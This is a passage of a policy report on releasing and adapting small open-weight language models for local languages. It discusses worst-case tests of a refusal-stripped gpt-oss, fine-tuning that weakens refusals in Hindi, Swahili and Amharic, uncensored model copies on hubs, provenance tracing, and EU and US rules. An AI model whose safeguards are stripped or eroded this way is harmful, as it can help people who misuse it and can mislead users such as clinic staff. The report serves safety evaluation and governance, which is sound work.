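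They first trained the 120-billion-parameter model until it refused almost nothing, without harming its general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on cybersecurity. They compared these with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both areas.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. In outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Extra cybersecurity training barely helped, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified model stayed below the "High" level, and the company released gpt-oss.

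The decision relied partly on marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm possible with the new model − harm possible with models already available

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new release scores two points above the best existing model, each looks almost harmless, but ten releases raise the best score by 20 points.

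These tests reveal little about whether fine-tuning in a local language accidentally weakens a model's refusals or honesty, because they covered biological weapons and hacking and used a model far too large for a phone. A developer could test for such accidents much more cheaply by fine-tuning copies of a small model on harmless local-language text. Hawkins and colleagues trained hundreds of such copies, so a large company could easily afford to do the same and publish the rates of refusal and invented answers before and after fine-tuning.

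Few developers report even worst-case tests of harmful modification. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the ten most downloaded model families of 2025, limited to one per organisation. Only gpt-oss came with such tests, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training. The documentation for Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which people often adapt, had one to three sentences on filtering unsafe training data and nothing on the other safeguards in the review. Developers may do more than they report, but someone choosing a model to adapt can't tell from the documentation whether they did.

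### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also stage the release by giving a small group access before it publishes the weights. One option is a fine-tuning service, which lets people train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer could invite teams working in Hausa, Javanese and Hindi, and test the model before and after each team's training. If refusals dropped sharply in Hindi, the developer could still change the model before publishing it. Casper and colleagues found that none of the ten model families' documentation mentioned staged release.

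Some technical forms of partial release work poorly offline. Splitting a model between a phone and a server requires a connection for every answer. Hardware locking restricts a model to approved, secure chips, which cheap phones may not have. Either might work as a temporary stage, but a clinic with no network eventually needs the whole model on an ordinary device.

Staged release also has a drawback for the people it is meant to protect. If a developer invites only well-known partners, a small university group working on Igala may wait months for a model that larger groups already have. The developer could reduce this problem by reserving places for groups working on languages it hasn't tested.

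### Testing the languages a model is advertised for

Saying that a model "supports" Swahili usually means that it can read and write the language to some degree, not that it refuses harmful requests in Swahili. Qwen2.5, for example, failed to refuse most of the harmful Swahili requests that Aziz and colleagues tried.

Testing every advertised language is affordable. For Tiny Aya's 70 languages, 200 harmful requests per language would produce 14,000 answers. Native speakers reading one answer a minute would need about 233 hours, which would cost about $4,200 at the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid. Writing good requests, testing honesty and using several readers per answer might raise the cost tenfold, but that would still be a small part of the cost of training a model.

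If the developer can't find readers for a language, it could list that language separately as one the model can write but nobody has tested for safety. Anyone adapting the model to that language would then know to test its safety first.

### What model hubs ask for and remove

Hugging Face, the main hub for open-weight models, lets people publish a model with very little information about it. A model card is a page describing what a model is for, how its makers trained it and where it fails. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* encourages people to write one but doesn't require it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on the hub and found that 67% had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, and cards tended to become shorter and more automated as people built new models from old ones.

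Hugging Face's content rules focus on severe and deliberate harms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the policy from August 2026, quotes a rule that uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that their content is used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts. When users flag a model as high risk, it considers making the model less visible, asking the owner to make it private, restricting who can download it, or disabling access.

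Even clear abuses get past this system. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics reported that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the hub readily undressed a photo of a clothed woman. In a letter, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) questioned what the company was doing to protect women and children, and Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission was examining the findings. A moderator would find it much harder to notice a text model that has accidentally stopped refusing in Hausa. The model may also not break any rule, since its maker meant no harm.

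Removing a model from one hub often leaves copies in circulation. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people, users copied them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The same is true of text models with refusals deliberately removed. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies that would survive if the originals were deleted.

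A hub has more influence over well-meaning adapters, because they have no reason to avoid it. On its upload form, the hub could ask which languages the adapter tested, on how many requests, and how the results compared with the original model. It could accept "not tested" as an answer, as long as that appeared on the model's page. Adapters could still lie, but many probably don't know that harmless training can weaken refusal, and they would learn this from the question.

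### Tracing which model came from which

A developer that finds a flaw in its model may want to warn everyone who has built on it. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the parent model in the `base_model` field. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the hub uses this field to show whether a model is a fine-tuned, quantized or merged version of another, or a set of LoRA weights for it.

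Laufer and colleagues describe a family tree that began with a single IBM model and grew to 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, 13 of which were just quantized copies. Across the hub, 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps from an original model, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

*The ATOM Report* (2026) counts descendants from the base_model field but leaves out re-uploads in formats for local use, such as GGUF. That is reasonable for measuring how many new models people make, but it omits the files that offline users run, including on phones. The base_model field also depends on what uploaders enter. If each step from one model to the next has a two-in-three chance of being properly recorded, only about 30% of three-step chains have a complete record (0.67³ = 0.30).

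Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights. Casper and colleagues report that checking whether two models are related takes little computation, but that mapping a whole hub would take millions of comparisons. Methods for tracing models merged from several parents are still lacking. A developer can also hide an identifying mark in a model's weights or in the text it writes. But fine-tuning, merging and quantization can make the marks in text undetectable, and a local-language model may go through all three.

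Licences with acceptable-use policies account for a growing share of downloads, but Laufer's team found that fine-tuned models tend to have more permissive licences than their parent models, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. An app maker who reads only the last licence in the chain may miss a restriction, such as a ban on commercial use. A licence also provides no way to detect a breach on a phone that never goes online.

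### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the person or organisation that develops it and first supplies it in the EU. In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) treats a developer who uploads a model to someone else's hub as the provider, rather than the hub.

As a guide, a language model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

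training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²² floating-point operations, just under the threshold, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³, well above it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models therefore probably apply to only some small models.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the European Commission counts a change as significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, they can usually use a threshold of a third of 10²³ floating-point operations instead.

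Local-language projects fall far below this threshold. If the original model had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, the Chichewa project would have needed about 1.3 trillion to reach the threshold, nearly 800 times as many as it used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning creates no provider duties, and explains that this is meant to let people build on existing models without excessive regulation. It adds that the guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

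However, the amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's refusals weaken. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless Hindi examples more than doubled Gemma 3 1B's compliance with harmful English requests. At 200 tokens each, those examples total 200,000 tokens. The threshold for a model originally trained on 2 trillion tokens would be more than three million times higher.

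Even a developer whose modification of a model crossed the threshold would only have to document the change, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy. These rules set no minimum standard for refusal or honesty.

Open-source models get further exemptions. Unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities or write documentation for companies that build on the model. The provider still has to publish a summary of the training data and some information about the model's abilities and limits. Someone adapting the model may therefore learn more about the sources of its training text than about how often it refuses requests in Hindi.

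Under the European Commission's conditions, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence bans commercial use, so Tiny Aya En-Thinker, whose licence does, wouldn't qualify. A licence can include proportionate safety restrictions, but it is less clear whether a developer could require anyone who adapts the model to publish a safety test with every modified version and still keep the exemption.

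The strongest duties, including adversarial testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents, apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, about 100 times the figure for the 4-billion-parameter example. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, which seems unlikely for a phone assistant.

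Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a provider to recall a general-purpose model, or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A recall can take a model off a hub but can't delete copies already on phones. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

An app maker who builds a model into a product may also have duties as the provider of an AI system. But the Act mainly covers the EU market. If a company in Uganda distributes a health app only to Ugandan clinics, its users will generally have to rely on Ugandan law.

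### American state laws and rules elsewhere

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 2,000 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, also target large frontier developers. These laws may apply to Google or OpenAI because of their biggest models, but they don't cover a team fine-tuning a phone-sized model on one graphics card.

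Several countries where people build local-language models began with nonbinding guidance on AI. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures. Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in 2023, and Kenya published a national AI strategy in 2025. None of these documents sets a refusal or honesty test for small models, but a project should check for newer binding rules before it launches an app.

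India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria have passed data protection laws. These matter if an app sends its logs to a server, because the logs may contain patients' questions, but they do little to ensure that the app's answers are right. Rules on medical devices, consumer protection and professional negligence may be more useful when an app gives a wrong dose, since they depend on what the product does rather than how much compute went into the model.

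### Reporting an incident

Suppose an offline app tells a mother to give her child twice the safe dose of a medicine, and the child becomes seriously ill. If the app used a model with systemic risk, the EU's AI Act would count this harm as a serious incident and require the model's provider to report it. This part of the Act places no such duty on providers of small models. A single poisoning would also fall far short of a catastrophe under California's law.

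Voluntary reporting has gaps too. The OECD's AI incident monitor builds entries such as *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) from news coverage. If a language model's advice leads to a poisoning in a remote district, the case may never make the news, and the family may not know that the advice came from a model.

A midwife could report the model on its hub page if she knew which model the app used. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. The discussion can warn other developers who adapt the model, but it is a bad place for details about a patient.

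A private address for reporting faults, which app makers and adapters pass along with the model, would work better. A useful report would include the question, the model's answer, the correct answer, the language and the exact version of the file. The app could identify the version by displaying the file's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, on its information screen. The adapter could then check whether the fault also appears in the original model or only after fine-tuning or compression. If it appears in the original, the developer needs to know, because other adapted versions may have it too.

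### The dispute over releasing small models

Supporters of open release emphasise access and control. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This argument is especially strong for languages that commercial services neglect. A university in Malawi with its own copy of a model can keep improving the model's Chichewa even if the foreign company that made it raises its prices or loses interest. If the model runs offline, patients' questions can also stay on the phone.

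Supporters can add that a small model gives criminals little help they can't already get, because it contains less knowledge than the larger, more capable models they can download. On this view, strict rules for small models would burden local teams without doing much to hinder criminals.

Critics reply that a release can't be undone and that the tools for making it safer are weak. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls technical safeguards for open-weight models immature. Many people harmed by an offline assistant would also have nobody to complain to, because they didn't choose the model or accept its licence and may not know who adapted it.

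The two sides are partly answering different questions. The argument that a model adds little risk works well for deliberate misuse, where the right comparison is with what a criminal could do without the model. For a nurse, the right comparison is with the help she would otherwise have. Suppose she makes five dosing mistakes in 1,000 cases when working alone and two with the app. Releasing the model then prevents harm, even though it sometimes gives wrong answers. But if she would make only one with a printed guide, replacing the guide with the app causes harm. A trial could compare clinics that use the app with clinics that use the guide, and its result might differ between languages.

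Rules aimed at the largest models mostly miss the harm that small models can do through many separate mistakes. If 100,000 people each ask an assistant ten health questions a week and one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, that makes 1,000 dangerous answers a week. None would count as a catastrophe on its own, and the model's training compute would not predict them. This gap isn't a reason to repeal the large-model rules, which weren't designed for this problem. Nor is it a reason to simply lower their compute thresholds, because that would give a team with three Hausa speakers the same paperwork as a multinational company.

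Restricting release could also push teams that adapt models towards worse ones. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models because most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. The national framing is debatable, but the starting model clearly matters, since Gemma 2 refused harmful Amharic requests much more often than Qwen2.5 did. If Google stopped publishing Gemma's weights, an Ethiopian team might well adapt Qwen instead.

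For small models, modest duties tied to use seem more promising than a ban on release. A developer that advertises a language could publish safety results for it, and an organisation that gives a health app to clinics could test the final version and provide a way to report mistakes. Regulators could enforce these duties against a company or a funded health programme, because they know who runs it, but would have much less success with an anonymous file that people pass around on memory cards.
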